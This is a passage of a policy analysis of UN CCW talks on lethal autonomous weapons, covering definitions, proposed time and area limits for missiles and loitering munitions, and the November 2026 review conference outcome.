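Several delegations played down the definition's importance, noting that a definition does not itself prohibit anything. Pakistan said that the legal consequences were set out elsewhere in the text, and France and Chile made similar points. They were right, and the duties in the December 2025 draft would not have been onerous for most missiles. States were to conduct legal reviews of the weapons, test them, train their users and make sure that someone could deactivate them "and/or" that they could destroy or disable themselves. A missile that self-destructs would meet that last requirement without a data link.

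But the states that own these missiles cannot know what the final duties will be. If the ICRC gets the requirements it wants for human supervision and intervention, a missile without a data link could fail to meet them no matter how short its flight. It is easier for a state to keep its missiles out of the definition now than to fight over each duty later. The United States had long considered a working definition unnecessary, but in a 2024 submission to the UN it acknowledged that disagreement about which weapons were in question had led to different expectations of the outcome.

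Air and missile defences raise the same concern. Czechia warned against a definition that would automatically cover systems that shoot down incoming threats, because these have to work under strict time limits. Few people want to ban the radar-guided guns that protect ships, although these guns select their targets in every ordinary sense.

### Limits that could apply whatever the label

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 also called for limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of engagements a system may undertake on its own. For weapons that can attack only once, some of these limits would be much more restrictive than others.

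A cap on engagements would have to apply to the whole attack, because it would do almost nothing if it applied to each weapon separately. A HARM, a Harpy or a Hornet drone destroys itself in its first attack, so it could never exceed a cap of one, and a commander could still launch a hundred of them.

A time limit is more useful. Suppose a Harpy may search for only 30 minutes. A unit could still keep an area under threat for six hours by launching 12 in turn, but someone would have to launch each one and could check a fresh picture of the area first. If they did, the last attack would rest on information that was half an hour old, plus the weapon's travel time, instead of six hours old. Needing 12 Harpys would also discourage units from doing this.

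An area limit works best for weapons that can measure their own position reliably. It would do little to constrain a short-range drone following a marked vehicle, unless the vehicle drove into a town and the software was set to end the pursuit at the boundary.

In the draft, these limits apply only to systems that meet the definition. A missile covered by the exclusion is therefore not subject to them, although the ordinary law of war still applies. New Zealand wanted states to read the exclusion narrowly, so that it would not exempt weapons from otherwise relevant safeguards. A simpler solution would be to apply the time and area limits to any weapon that searches for its target after launch. The US directive already imposes such limits on both of its classes.

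An LRASM that had lost its link would then have to break off after a set time, whether or not people agreed that it "selects" its target. The sailor who chose the ship would have to decide in advance how long that choice remained valid. But the draft contains no figures, so a state could comply by setting a limit longer than its missile's fuel would last. Governments are also unlikely to show one another their missiles' settings.

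### The November 2026 review conference

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Austria was disappointed and told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. One of these was a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair had removed it because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties, according to a United Nations transcript of 3 September.

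Support for binding rules had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 66 parties to the CCW. Before the review conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting those negotiations.

About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, Khaama Press reported, citing Reuters. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so one objection was enough to block the proposal.

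The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol to the CCW. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while WFTV reported that Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are reasonable, because states had never before agreed to develop an instrument on these weapons, but those that oppose a treaty can still veto one in 2028.

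The ICRC regretted the outcome and urged states to act on an October resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. According to Anews, 163 states backed the resolution's call to negotiate an instrument. That is more than the number of parties to the CCW, because the General Assembly includes countries that never joined it. It is also well above the number that supported binding rules in Geneva, perhaps partly because a state can vote for an "instrument" without committing itself to a treaty.

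Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly as another place to negotiate. States could adopt a treaty there by majority vote, with a definition broad enough to cover blind HARM shots and long searches for a chosen ship. But the treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia, which own many of these missiles, would be unlikely to join.
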